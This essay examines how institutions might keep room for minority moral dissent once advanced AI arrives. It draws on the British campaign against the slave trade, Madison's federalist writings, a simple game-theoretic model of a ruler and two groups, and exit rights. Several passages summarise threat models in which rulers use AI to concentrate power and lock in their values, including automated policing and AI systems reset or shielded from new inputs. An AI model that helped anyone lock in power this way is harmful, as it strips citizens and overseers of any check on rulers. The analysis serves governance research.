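# Designing institutions that keep room for minority moral dissent after advanced AI

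## What dissenting minorities relied on, and what advanced AI would change

Minority moral dissent is a small group's open or concealed disagreement with a moral rule or practice that most people, or those in power, accept. For example, Quakers in eighteenth-century Britain condemned the slave trade as a sin when it was legal and lucrative. Groups like theirs depend on enabling conditions, the circumstances that let a dissenting minority survive, organise and persuade, such as being able to leave, confer in private, be heard and withhold cooperation. Advanced artificial intelligence could weaken these conditions, chiefly by making surveillance cheap and human labour dispensable. Writers on AI governance have proposed ways to protect the conditions deliberately, from rights of migration and private communication to AI agents that refuse unlawful orders. The proposals differ most in what they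 require of the powerful. A few might work even against a dominant ruler, while others need several rival powers to check one another, or the consent of whoever rules.

Moral dissent overlaps with crime, ordinary political opposition and eccentricity. A smuggler breaks a rule for gain and may have no objection to it, whereas a dissenter who breaks a rule claims that it is wrong. An opposition party usually appeals to values that the government shares, and disputes who should hold office or which policy serves those values best. A moral dissenter disputes something that both parties take for granted. Eccentrics live unusually but don't ask others to change. A group can move from eccentricity to dissent, as British Quakers did over slaving. In 1758 their leadership urged members to give it up, and from 1761 it required them to avoid it. In the 1780s they began to call on everyone else to stop.

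### The campaign against the slave trade, 1787–1807

In June 1783 the Quakers' national assembly, the London Yearly Meeting, appointed a committee on the slave trade, partly under pressure from North American Quakers. A month later six Quakers began to meet informally about the same issue. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, thinks the six stayed separate from the official committee to reach readers outside the sect. They sent anti-slavery extracts to newspapers from Newcastle to Bath, while some 150 Quaker correspondents in the provinces handed out 11,000 copies of the official committee's tract. When the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade formed in London in May 1787, it took over this network, and three-quarters of its committee were Quakers. The same year the prime minister, William Pitt, asked his friend William Wilberforce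 to speak for the campaign in the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Wilberforce makes the case*.

Petitioning began in earnest when abolitionists in Manchester wrote to the mayor or chief magistrate of every principal town in Great Britain, asking for petitions like their own. The historian Seymour Drescher counts about two hundred petitions to the Commons in 1788. More than half asked for abolition, and these came from 93 towns, boroughs and counties. One Manchester petition carried 10,639 signatures, though women could not sign (Understanding Slavery, *Campaigning against Slavery*). The immediate results were limited to a Privy Council inquiry and an act that restricted how many captives a ship could carry in proportion to its tonnage. In 1791 the Commons rejected an abolition bill by 163 votes to 88 (It Wisnae Us, *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*).

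That defeat led some supporters to boycott slave-grown sugar. William Fox, a Baptist pamphleteer working independently of the Society, told readers that whoever ate a pound of sugar consumed two ounces of human flesh. By the end of 1791 his printer had produced 70,000 copies, and Thomas Clarkson, the Society's travelling organiser, estimated that 25,000 families had given up West Indian sugar. Petitioning resumed early in 1792, and this time the Commons received 519 petitions for abolition, 185 of them from Scotland, according to the National Library of Scotland. Drescher estimates that they carried 390,000 signatures, based on records of only 44 petitions. Jones thinks the total is slightly high because newspapers tended to report the big towns.

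On 2 April 1792 the Commons voted for "gradual" abolition, and later that month it set the date at 1796. The Lords opened a separate inquiry but had heard only five days of evidence by August 1793. The execution of Louis XVI in January 1793 and the war with France that followed made any mass movement look inspired by the French Revolution, and the campaign lost support. The London committee met in May 1804 for the first time in seven years. It avoided public meetings and worked through MPs and trusted correspondents until the Abolition Act received Royal Assent on 25 March 1807. Meanwhile the trade continued, and between 1791 and 1800 alone ships from British ports carried nearly 400,000 Africans to the Americas, according to Royal Museums Greenwich.

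### What the campaign depended on

Five conditions that helped dissenters stand out in this history: somewhere to go, private meetings and print, petitions that Parliament would receive, the power to boycott, and officials open to persuasion. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Having a place to move to helped the British campaigners least. In 1786 philanthropists, several of them future abolitionists, backed a plan to settle poor Black Londoners in Sierra Leone, on a coast where slave traders still operated. By September 1788 disease had cut the settlers to 130, and two months later local Africans razed the town. Other places helped the campaigners more as a source of evidence. In 1785 the Quaker committee set out to collect testimony from North American Quakers about the advantages of having given up slaves, to use in persuading West Indian merchants. Enslaved people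 had no lawful way to leave, and HistPhil (2023) credits their resistance, along with the persistence of activists in Britain, with reviving the British movement after the 1790s.

Privacy had a much clearer effect. The organisers of 1792 expected planters and merchants to raise counter-petitions if news of the plan got out, so they prepared in secret. William Dickson, who toured Scotland for the Society, had instructions to leave the plan in writing only with "confidential" friends. Country gentlemen were to hand out a digest of the parliamentary evidence as though from a private sense of duty, and to say nothing about petitions until the day came. The West India lobby presented no counter-petitions that year. The campaign was hiding its purpose from the public it was educating, which is a problem for anyone who defends private organisation as a way to teach candour. The Society also campaigned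 openly in print, issuing 76,758 copies of its publications in its first year.

Petitions let people without a vote put a matter before Parliament, but Parliament did not have to act on them. Jones suspects that public anger prompted the Privy Council inquiry of 1788, and that the inquiry then weakened the petitions by moving the argument away from the public. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, compiled about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 and found that MPs' positions did not follow support for abolition in their constituencies. Their voting data come from the 1833 debates on slavery itself, so they cannot establish what petitions achieved in 1792, but the finding is a reason not to assume that petitions work by themselves.

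The boycott needed nobody's permission and was open to women. Many historians judge that it failed in its direct aim of ending the trade by shrinking demand. Jones values it because it recruited people whom the petitions had left out, and the petitions of 1792 drew on them. The last condition, officials who could be persuaded, probably decided the outcome. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* attributes the final success more to strong supporters in Parliament than to mass support, and the record of 1804–07 is consistent with this. In 1806 the committee asked selected supporters to write to their MPs separately, so that the letters would look spontaneous. The same year, a bill against the trade with foreign colonies passed the Commons by 35 votes to 13 before the West India lobby realized how much trade it would stop.

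### The argument from moral error

The case for keeping room for people like these rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every society so far has held grave moral errors without recognising them, so present societies probably do too.
2. Correction has often begun with minorities.
3. A society that cannot hear its minorities may therefore keep its errors.

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe, meaning serious, large-scale wrongdoing in which many of its members share. He points out that the Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. Nearly every other society has had blind spots as bad, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first without any. He also asks us to suppose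 that someone is 95% confident in each of fifteen independent claims, such as that current prison policy is not a catastrophe, or that the treatment of animals is not. The chance that all fifteen are true is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, about 46%, so at least one is probably false.

Williams calls that figure conservative, since a full list would be longer. But it depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a person's moral judgments tend to be right or wrong together because they share a source, the chance of at least one error falls towards the 5% attached to each. The historical argument does not need this assumption and seems stronger. Both arguments work only if moral views can be wrong, and Williams says he is writing for moral realists, who think moral claims can be true or false whatever anyone believes. Others can read "error" as a practice that a society would give up if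 it knew more, which is enough for what follows.

The premise about minorities draws on John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living", which holds that the experience of people who live by an ethical claim is a test of it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson wrote an early paper on this idea, *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), and has since applied it to abolition. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how anyone can tell moral progress from mere change without assuming the answer. She proposes that a change has a better claim to be progress if it came about through learning, by reducing bias or by trying out new ways of living. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she adds that systematic moral biases are more likely to give way when all affected parties help to set up and interpret the experiments. The minority matters because the people whom a practice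 harms, or who have learned to live without it, hold evidence that the majority lacks. For example, Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved writer, brought the case of the slave ship *Zong* to the English campaigner Granville Sharp in 1783. Good intentions among the majority were a poor substitute for such evidence. The University of Bath's account of one of Anderson's lectures, *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, describes the slave trader John Newton, a deeply religious man who felt no scruple about his work until later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

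All of this relies heavily on one unusual case, British abolition. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, finds no enduring or successful moral advocacy against slavery anywhere before the British movement. If abolition depended on a few rare circumstances, losing them might mean losing a correction that nothing else would have supplied, even though the same history suggests that minorities are an unreliable corrective. Figueroa and Fouka's account also limits the premise, because minorities began the correction but a much larger and richer group had to take it up. Being a Quaker predicted membership of the abolition society better than anything else they measured, yet they argue that the movement gained its power from rising manufacturers who drew little income from slavery.

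Williams separates recognising a wrong from being able to change it, and stresses that knowledge does no good until it reaches the people who decide. His example of a society disabling its own ability to correct a wrong is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but which was never ratified. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Silencing a minority does similar damage at an earlier stage, because the people who decide never learn that there is a question. Williams would also consider further compromises of privacy to speed up moral discovery, by helping researchers collect social and psychological data. This is in tension with protecting dissenting minorities, since such data would have badly exposed the organisers of 1792.

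One objection is that room for dissent also protects cruel causes. Supporters of the slave trade petitioned both Houses too, according to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*, and in 1789 they included associations of Liverpool sailmakers, coopers and bakers. People can also found a colony to keep slaves as well as to free them. One reply is to limit what is protected to a few freedoms: speaking, gathering, leaving, and withholding one's own labour and money, but not holding power over people who cannot do the same. This limit easily separates slaveholders from abolitionists. It works much less well in disputes about who counts as a person or a victim, as with two of Williams's examples, abortion and the slaughter of animals, because whoever draws the line has already decided the moral question. This is a real drawback, so the defence has to be comparative. A cruel minority with a petition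 still has to persuade somebody, whereas a society that has shut out all its dissenters has no such check on its own cruelty.

### What advanced AI would change

Transformative AI means AI that can do most economically and militarily important work, changing society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some authors assume more capable AI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean that developers could build a system that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. It also gives the standard definition of lock-in, which is that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was "notable uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long-run" until then, and only "a much smaller set of possibilities" has any real likelihood afterwards. Examples would be human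 extinction, or a moment after which all powerful actors hold values from a narrow range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

Lock-in, by this definition, does not require a frozen society. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that lock-in is a matter of degree, with no exact threshold for how much uncertainty must disappear. Abolitionists who failed in 1792 could try again in 1804, but a moral minority that fails before a lock-in of values may not get another chance.

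Advanced AI could weaken each of the conditions that dissenters relied on. Dissenters can leave only if some place is beyond the ruler's reach, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list stopping others from settling uninhabited parts of space among the few things a dominant institution would need to do to stay dominant. Private meetings and print were safe partly because watching everyone was expensive, and they expect surveillance to become cheap for an institution whose loyal AI systems far outnumber people. A government that no longer needs petitioners' work or taxes could ignore any number of petitions, and boycotts and strikes hurt only those who need the buyers or workers. AI systems built to hold fixed goals could replace officials whom dissenters might have persuaded, perhaps enforcing one constitution indefinitely, and Forethought adds that rulers might design later generations to approve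 of the regime. These claims concern what a power that already dominates could do, and Finnveden and his co-authors say explicitly that they are not estimating how likely it is. The technology could also help dissenters, who would no longer need £1,100 to print a year's pamphlets. Whether that help would matter depends on who controls the systems, and Forethought expects leaders to gain the ability to prevent rebellion unless someone deliberately constrains it.

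The British case suggests that finding the moral error was not the main obstacle to ending the slave trade. Jones reports that by the last quarter of the eighteenth century hardly anyone was attempting a serious intellectual defence of slavery. After the vote of April 1792, the London committee complained that the Commons had agreed the trade was cruel and unjust and had then allowed it to continue. Wise AI advisers might find a society's moral errors without any dissenters, and faster than a campaign that took twenty years, but an adviser in 1792 would have told those MPs something they already accepted.

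It also matters who controls what the advisers may conclude. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution determined to keep its values could reset its AI systems to an earlier state, shield them from inputs that might change their judgment and, in the extreme case, halt philosophical progress altogether. A ruler who wanted to silence human dissenters would have the same reason to control AI advisers in these ways. The objection is strongest in a world where many advisers answer to different people and may publish conclusions that embarrass the government. But the advisers' usefulness there would depend on privacy, publication and a right to contradict, which human dissenters also need.

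## When a right survives without the goodwill of the strongest

A legislature can turn most of the conditions British abolitionists relied on into written rights to leave, meet, petition and refuse to buy. But writing down a right does not in itself give people strong enough to ignore it a reason to respect it. A right is self-enforcing when those able to violate it respect it because they would lose more than they gain by violating it. This distinction between written and self-enforcing rights was central to the argument over the United States Constitution.

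### Parchment barriers

James Madison (1788) asked in *The Federalist 48* whether it was enough to write the limits of the legislature, the executive and the courts into a constitution and trust "these parchment barriers". Most American states had done so, and he thought the results were poor. Virginia's constitution required the three departments to stay separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature decided disputes that belonged to the courts and was making a habit of directing the executive. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their posts, so they were in a bad position to object.

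Madison's other example was Pennsylvania, where a council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to review whether the state had followed its constitution. It found that the legislature had violated trial by jury and had changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed. The legislature had also passed a great number of laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider. That breach matters most for dissenters, because a small group cannot petition against a bill it has not seen. Madison attributed some of these violations to the war, but most to the design of the government.

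Madison had made a similar complaint in 1787 about the Articles of Confederation, the first American union. Congress could not make the states pay their share, and the union's founders had trusted to the states' justice, good faith and honour. Madison called this "a mistaken confidence". Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) write in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* that each state had an incentive to let the others pay. Madison's remedy, in *Federalist 51*, was to give the officers of each department both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others.

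That remedy protects departments of government, whose members have offices to defend. A religious sect or a group of anti-slavery campaigners has no such offices, so it usually depends on other citizens to defend its rights, and they need a reason to do so.

### A ruler and two groups

The political scientist Barry Weingast gave a standard account of why officials respect limits on their power. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits only when it is in their interest, which depends on whether enough citizens would react together. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) starts from a society with one sovereign, who controls the government, and two citizens, who have to police it.

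This example has the same outline, with illustrative numbers. A ruler governs two groups, A and B. Each group can challenge the ruler, for instance by striking or withholding taxes, which lowers its own payoff by 1. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join, in which case it restores everyone's rights and leaves the ruler with nothing.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
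| The ruler respects everyone's rights | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler abuses B and nobody resists | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| The ruler abuses B and only B resists | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| The ruler abuses B and only A resists | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| The ruler abuses B and both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the ruler has turned on B. Whether or not B resists, A gets 7 by challenging the ruler and 8 by staying at home, so A stays at home. B expects this and gives in, because a lone challenge would cut its payoff from 2 to 1. The ruler foresees this and turns on B, which yields 4 instead of 2. B loses its rights even though a joint challenge would have lowered A's payoff by only 1 and raised B's by 5.

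The ruler's success depends on abusing only one group. If the ruler abused both, each would be left with 2, and a joint challenge would bring each 7. Each group would still have to trust the other to join the challenge, but neither would gain by staying out if the other joined.

A has a reason to help B only if it fears being next. Once B has lost, the ruler faces the same choice about A, and B has no reason to help. Let q be the chance that the ruler will abuse A in a second round if nobody stops it now. If A helps B, it gets 7 now and 8 later, for a total of 15. If A doesn't help, it gets 8 now and can expect 8 − 6q later, for a total of 16 − 6q. Helping is better when q is more than 1/6, so A can have a reason to help even if it thinks its own abuse is unlikely.

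Weingast sees an example of such help in the American election of 1800. The Federalist party under President John Adams had used its powers in ways that made Madison and Jefferson think the Constitution had failed. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Weingast argues that enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson to switch sides and remove Adams. Those voters correspond to group A, since their own party was in power and not threatening them. They may have had other reasons for switching, and voting takes much less effort and risk than a strike or a revolt, so this is an easy case.

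In this account, A and B can use written rights to judge when to act. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe the rule of law as an equilibrium, a stable pattern in which citizens punish violations because they expect others to do the same. They argue that this needs a shared standard for what deserves punishment, and that the standard must be open, stable, general and clear. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* likewise lists publicly established, sufficiently clear limits on the ruler among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution, along with terms that benefit both sides. Madison thought legislatures were more dangerous than executives partly because their powers were vague, which let them hide an encroachment under "complicated and indirect measures". If A can't tell whether the ruler has overstepped, it can't expect others to conclude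 that the ruler has.

The weak point for minority moral dissent is q, because a majority may be quite sure that a ruler who silences an unpopular sect will never come for ordinary people, and it may be right. A right that covers all assemblies gives the majority more reason to worry than a privilege for Quakers would, because a ruler who breaks it has broken everybody's right. Concern for others can also motivate people to help. The people who signed the petitions of 1792 were not afraid of being enslaved themselves. In the example, A would help B even with no fear for itself if it cared about B's losses more than one-sixth as much as its own. Dissenting movements try to create that kind of concern, so a movement that has only just begun can rely on it least.

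### When resistance may fail

The example so far assumes that a joint challenge always succeeds. Now it succeeds only with probability p. If both groups will resist, a ruler who abuses B keeps 4 when the challenge fails and gets 0 when it succeeds, an average of 4(1 − p). Respecting rights is worth 2, so the threat deters the ruler only if p is at least 1/2.

B's calculation is different. If it resists alongside A, it ends with 7 when they win and 1 when they lose, an average of 1 + 6p. If it submits, it has 2. So B resists as long as p is at least 1/6, and below that it gives up. Provided A is willing to join in, there are three cases:

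| Chance that a joint challenge succeeds | What the ruler does | What B does | What an observer sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 or more | Respects B's rights | Has nothing to resist | Peace |
| From 1/6 up to 1/2 | Abuses B | Resists | Open conflict |
| Below 1/6 | Abuses B | Submits | Peace |

Observers could easily mistake the peace in the last row for consent. The first row is also misleading, because a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.6 would have no visible effect. The ruler would still respect every right, and a country could lose most of its protection before the first violation.

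A is likely to drop out before B does. Helping now protects A later only if the challenge succeeds, so A helps when p, the chance of success, multiplied by q, the chance that A is the next target, is more than 1/6. If A thinks q is 1/4, it helps only when p is above 2/3. When p is between 1/2 and 2/3, the two groups together could still deter the ruler, but A would not help, and the ruler would know that.

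The thresholds and the order of events depend on the numbers in the example, and nobody has measured p for a real country. If the police identified and punished everyone who took part in a challenge, so that each group lost 4 instead of 1, B would resist only when p was at least 2/3. Abuse would then begin without any open conflict.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument that AI would lower p without anyone planning it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. That dependence puts a steady pressure on them that hardly anyone notices because it has never been absent. As AI replaces people, both influences weaken, even if no AI system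 ever tries to seize power.

The argument about states is based on the work of the historian Charles Tilly. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave governments reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats have needed some public acquiescence. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and states that live on taxes on AI profits have little incentive to represent people who contribute almost nothing. Companies that gain from automation can also use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to change the situation by voting.

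In the example, automated labour makes strikes and tax refusals less painful for the ruler, which changes the ruler's payoff as well as the odds that a challenge succeeds. Suppose machines keep enough of the economy running that even a successful challenge leaves the ruler with 1 instead of 0. Abuse is then worth 4 − 3p, so p, the probability of a successful challenge, has to reach 2/3 to deter the ruler.

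Automated policing affects whether A and B can organise, since they have to find each other and agree on a day. It also removes people who might have refused an order. Dragu and Polborn argue that law limits rulers partly by coordinating the administrators who carry out policy. When everyone knows which orders are illegitimate, each official can expect colleagues to refuse too. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, give a more selfish reason to refuse. Civil servants and police officers who expect the next government to be law-abiding also expect that it won't uphold unlawful acts, so they do better not to comply with them. Neither reason applies to a machine that follows any order.

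Armies and inner circles matter in a similar way. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models leaders who need supporters to win power and are then tempted not to reward them. To recruit them, a leader has to accept constraints that make the promised rewards believable. A leader with automated forces needs fewer recruits and can do without some of those constraints. Forethought imagines the extreme case of a Stalin whose politburo, police and army all consist of copies of himself. A small faction that controlled automated forces could also use them to seize power, but even without a coup, a lawful government would face the same change in its incentives.

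Kulveit and his co-authors make a conceptual argument, and its historical premise needs a qualification. Caribbean planters depended completely on enslaved workers, but they used force instead of granting them rights. Needing people's work protects those people only if they can withhold it. If AI made forced labour easier to supervise, a state could therefore become more dangerous even to citizens whose labour it still needs. The disempowerment argument is strongest for countries where people can already strike, quit and vote, because people there have those powers to lose.

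The nearest existing comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. A ruler who can sell oil abroad has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Of the world's 42 monarchies, 34 are constitutional and eight are absolute, and most of the absolute ones are rich in oil. This suggests a link, but monarchies are a small and unusual sample, and Norway, a constitutional monarchy, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may do more to preserve a form of government than to create one. That would be somewhat reassuring for established democracies, but not for people whose rights are already weak.

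Oil pays for soldiers, police and clerks but does not replace them, so the ruler of an oil state still depends on people who might refuse an order. AI could replace many of these people. But governments usually control the oil under their territory, while private companies own most advanced AI systems. A state that lived on AI profits might need those companies' cooperation much more than oil states need their citizens'. The companies, rather than the public, would then be able to check the ruler, and they might have no interest in protecting a dissenting sect.

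### Replies to the argument

Advanced AI could strengthen citizens and courts as well as rulers, for instance by giving a small organisation the legal help of a large one. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government would be less oppressive than human government, because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and do not judge people more harshly when hungry or in a bad mood. A dissenter who faces a hostile magistrate might well prefer the algorithm. However, Sparks and Jayaram make their argument conditional on citizens having equal influence over the officials who use the algorithm, so that it does not simply carry out the will of its creators. A dominant ruler would remove that equal influence, and one who controlled the computing power could also switch off the AI that citizens use.

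The change may also be slow, and people may fight it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička instead expects mobilisation, conflict and very different rates of adoption across countries. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail, and workers who think AI will leave them powerless might organise long before it does.

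Jedlička's point about timing is important. A and B are strongest while p is still high, so a group that expects p to fall has a reason to demand protections now. But he shows that resistance is likely, not that it would succeed. Kulveit and his co-authors can also reply that competition displaces the firms and officials who hold back from using AI. In their simplified projection, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is roughly right, workers would most need to organise while their wages were still high.

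A related reply is that people can hand work to AI without losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. This is correct, and it makes the disempowerment argument easier to check, since we can ask whether anybody could still replace a particular system. But those options may not last, because they are themselves rights that someone would have to defend.

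Finally, rival states and firms would remain. Forethought lists other countries among the main sources of disruption for anyone trying to control the future, and global hegemony as one of the things that could end that disruption. Rivals clearly reduce the risk that one set of values takes over everywhere, but they do less for dissenters inside each country. In Tilly's history, military rivalry helped ordinary people because rulers needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. If armies and industries run on AI, the same rivalry pushes each ruler to spend on machines rather than people, and two hostile dictatorships can both silence their minorities. Rival firms help only while they are independent of the government and of one another. Jedlička describes leading AI research in the United States as the work of a handful of corporations with close ties to government agencies and the military.

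None of these replies removes the problem, but together they show that it depends on circumstances. A government with many rivals, a slow transition and well-equipped citizens would face a fairly high p. We don't know which world will arrive, so we have reason to ask what each protection would need in order to work.

### The power test

Concentration of power means a state in which one or a few actors can impose their will without needing the cooperation of others. The power test asks what would happen to a protection under such conditions, and gives three possible grades:

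1. *Holds against a dominant power.* The protection would still work if nobody could challenge the ruler. In the example p would be zero, so the threat of resistance does nothing, and the protection has to reduce the ruler's gain from abuse. Abusing B would have to be worth 2 or less instead of 4, because it was technically impossible or too expensive to be worthwhile.
2. *Needs several rival powers.* The protection works while other actors are strong enough to make a violation costly and have a reason to do so. In the example this means that p is at least 1/2 and A is willing to turn out.
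3. *Needs the consent of whoever rules.* The ruler could profitably abuse B and chooses not to.

A right that depends on a ruler's consent can still be valuable, and a kind ruler may respect it for decades. But people who know that it depends on the ruler's mood will take care not to displease the ruler. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Hamilton follows, says that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will", even if they never do so. In his example, a slave whose generous master never interferes is still likely to act in ways that please the master. Moral dissenters would suffer from this more than most people, since they set out to say things that the powerful may not want to hear.

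The test is whether a later and stronger ruler could undo a protection without losing much. Proposals are not graded by how they would start, because nearly all of them need the consent of some present government to get started, and almost all would receive the lowest grade. Applying the test means identifying who would refuse to go along with a violation, what the ruler would lose by their refusal, and whether the ruler would still need them after automation. For example, a judge's order protects a dissenter only if the police will carry it out, and a ruler whose police are machines may not need to persuade anyone to ignore it.

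*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that governments treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, the state and enterprises, and build checks and balances among the four. It states that federalism, checks and balances and civil liberties "presuppose a governance structure capable of distributing power", and it leaves authoritarian systems to a separate inquiry. The proposal might therefore help keep power spread out in a country where it already is, but it offers nothing to dissenters under a ruler who has no rivals left.

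## The right to leave and to found communities elsewhere

Dissenters who can neither change a society nor live safely in it may still be able to leave. Several philosophers have designed political orders around this option, in which many communities live by different rules and people can move between them or found new ones. These orders need an enforcer strong enough to stop a community from holding its members by force, but their designers say much less about who would restrain that enforcer.

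### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving a state, community or service, and voice means trying to change it from within by complaint, petition, vote or protest. Hirschman mainly studied how each affects the other. A credible threat to leave strengthens a complaint, because managers listen to customers they could lose. But when people do leave, the most demanding often go first. If a public school gets worse, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it may move their children to a private school, and the head teacher hears fewer complaints. Hirschman noticed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile.

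Leaving can make it harder for a moral minority to persuade the society it left. If every British Quaker had moved to Pennsylvania in 1783, Parliament would have heard much less about the slave trade. People who leave can still teach by example, as the North American Quakers did with their testimony about giving up slaves, but somebody had to be in Britain to use that testimony.

### East Germany in 1989

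East Germany ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973. Article 12 gives everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own, yet the Berlin Wall stood until 1989. The government had built it in 1961, after some 2.7 million people had left for the West, many of them young and skilled. The government also got rid of critics by letting them leave. In 1976 it let the singer Wolf Biermann travel to Cologne for a concert and then took away his citizenship. Over about 25 years it released more than 30,000 political prisoners to West Germany in return for payment.

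In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. About 344,000 people moved from East to West Germany that year. Meanwhile the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". On 9 November the government opened the Wall.

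In a 1993 essay in *World Politics* on the fate of East Germany, Hirschman concluded that emigration had weakened protest for most of the country's history, as his earlier account of exit and voice would predict, but that in 1989 the two had reinforced each other. The departures were so numerous and public that people could see how many others shared their discontent. They also alarmed citizens who wanted to stay and reform the country, some of whom demonstrated.

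The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German counties in a 2003 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell. They argue that departures signal discontent but also break up the circles of friends and colleagues through which people organise. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of emigration from that of local grievances, which would increase both emigration and protest, but grievances alone would not easily explain why protest fell where emigration was highest.

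Two features of the case make it a poor guide to the future. West Germany treated East Germans as its own citizens and had to admit them, and very few other dissenters have such a guarantee. The East German state also needed the people who were leaving, and by the autumn its hospitals and factories were short of staff. If machines had run them, the same exodus would have done the government much less harm, and it might have welcomed its critics' departure. So advanced AI could make threats to leave ineffective even where people can still leave.

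### Who would enforce the right to leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and a few dozen others, and asks whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He finds this impossible to believe. He proposes a framework in which any group may found a community on any principles and try to attract members, but may not impose its vision on anyone else.

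Part of Nozick's argument is that filtering, which means trying out many societies and discarding the bad ones, requires less knowledge than designing the best society in advance, because nobody has to describe that society beforehand. In his framework, people do the filtering by moving. Some communities empty, others grow, and others copy what works. Failed ideas stay on record, so people can try them again when conditions change, whereas a mutation lost in biological evolution is hard to recover.

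But this filter tests whether a community is good for its members. A community that grows rich by exploiting outsiders may attract people for that reason, and Liverpool grew quickly while its merchants traded in slaves. Animals can't move to a kinder community, nor can people whom no community will admit. The British abolitionists objected to what their country did to people outside it, and under Nozick's framework their objection would have had an effect only if enough Britons had chosen to leave.

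Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. He lists difficult cases. A community may have paid for someone's education on the understanding that they would stay and use it. A leaver may be abandoning a family or escaping punishment, and someone has to decide what property they can take. Children have to learn that other ways of life exist, though their parents may have moved to keep them from finding out. Nozick calls the problem of who would control the authority difficult and important, but sets it aside, saying that he has nothing to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

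He also believes a free system would let people give up their freedom by contract, even by selling themselves into slavery. If everybody signed away the right to leave, the framework would stop operating only until the next generation came of age. This reassurance depends on older generations dying and children growing up with minds of their own. Advanced AI could undermine both assumptions, since Forethought expects indefinite lifespans and designed offspring. A community could then keep its original members permanently, or raise children who never wanted to leave.

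According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks Nozick's minimal state would ruin the framework because a state has interests of its own. His alternative, the "liberal archipelago", has as little central power as possible. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) describes it as a society of societies that no single authority creates or controls. Each community enforces its own beliefs, however illiberal, but must tolerate the others. Prohibitions on slavery and physical coercion protect members' right to leave. Kukathas accepts that such an order could contain genital mutilation and the physical oppression of women, and that it would leave children at the mercy of their groups. He still prefers it to a state with the authority to decide what is morally right for people who disagree about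 it.

This avoids an overly powerful enforcer by leaving it unclear who would enforce anything. Someone detained by a strong community would need help from other communities, which are supposed to stay out of its affairs. Baccarini and Perhat also ask why the limit falls where it does. If the consciences of powerful members can justify mutilating a girl and keeping her from school, it is hard to see why they can't also justify stopping her from leaving, or suppressing sin in a neighboring community.

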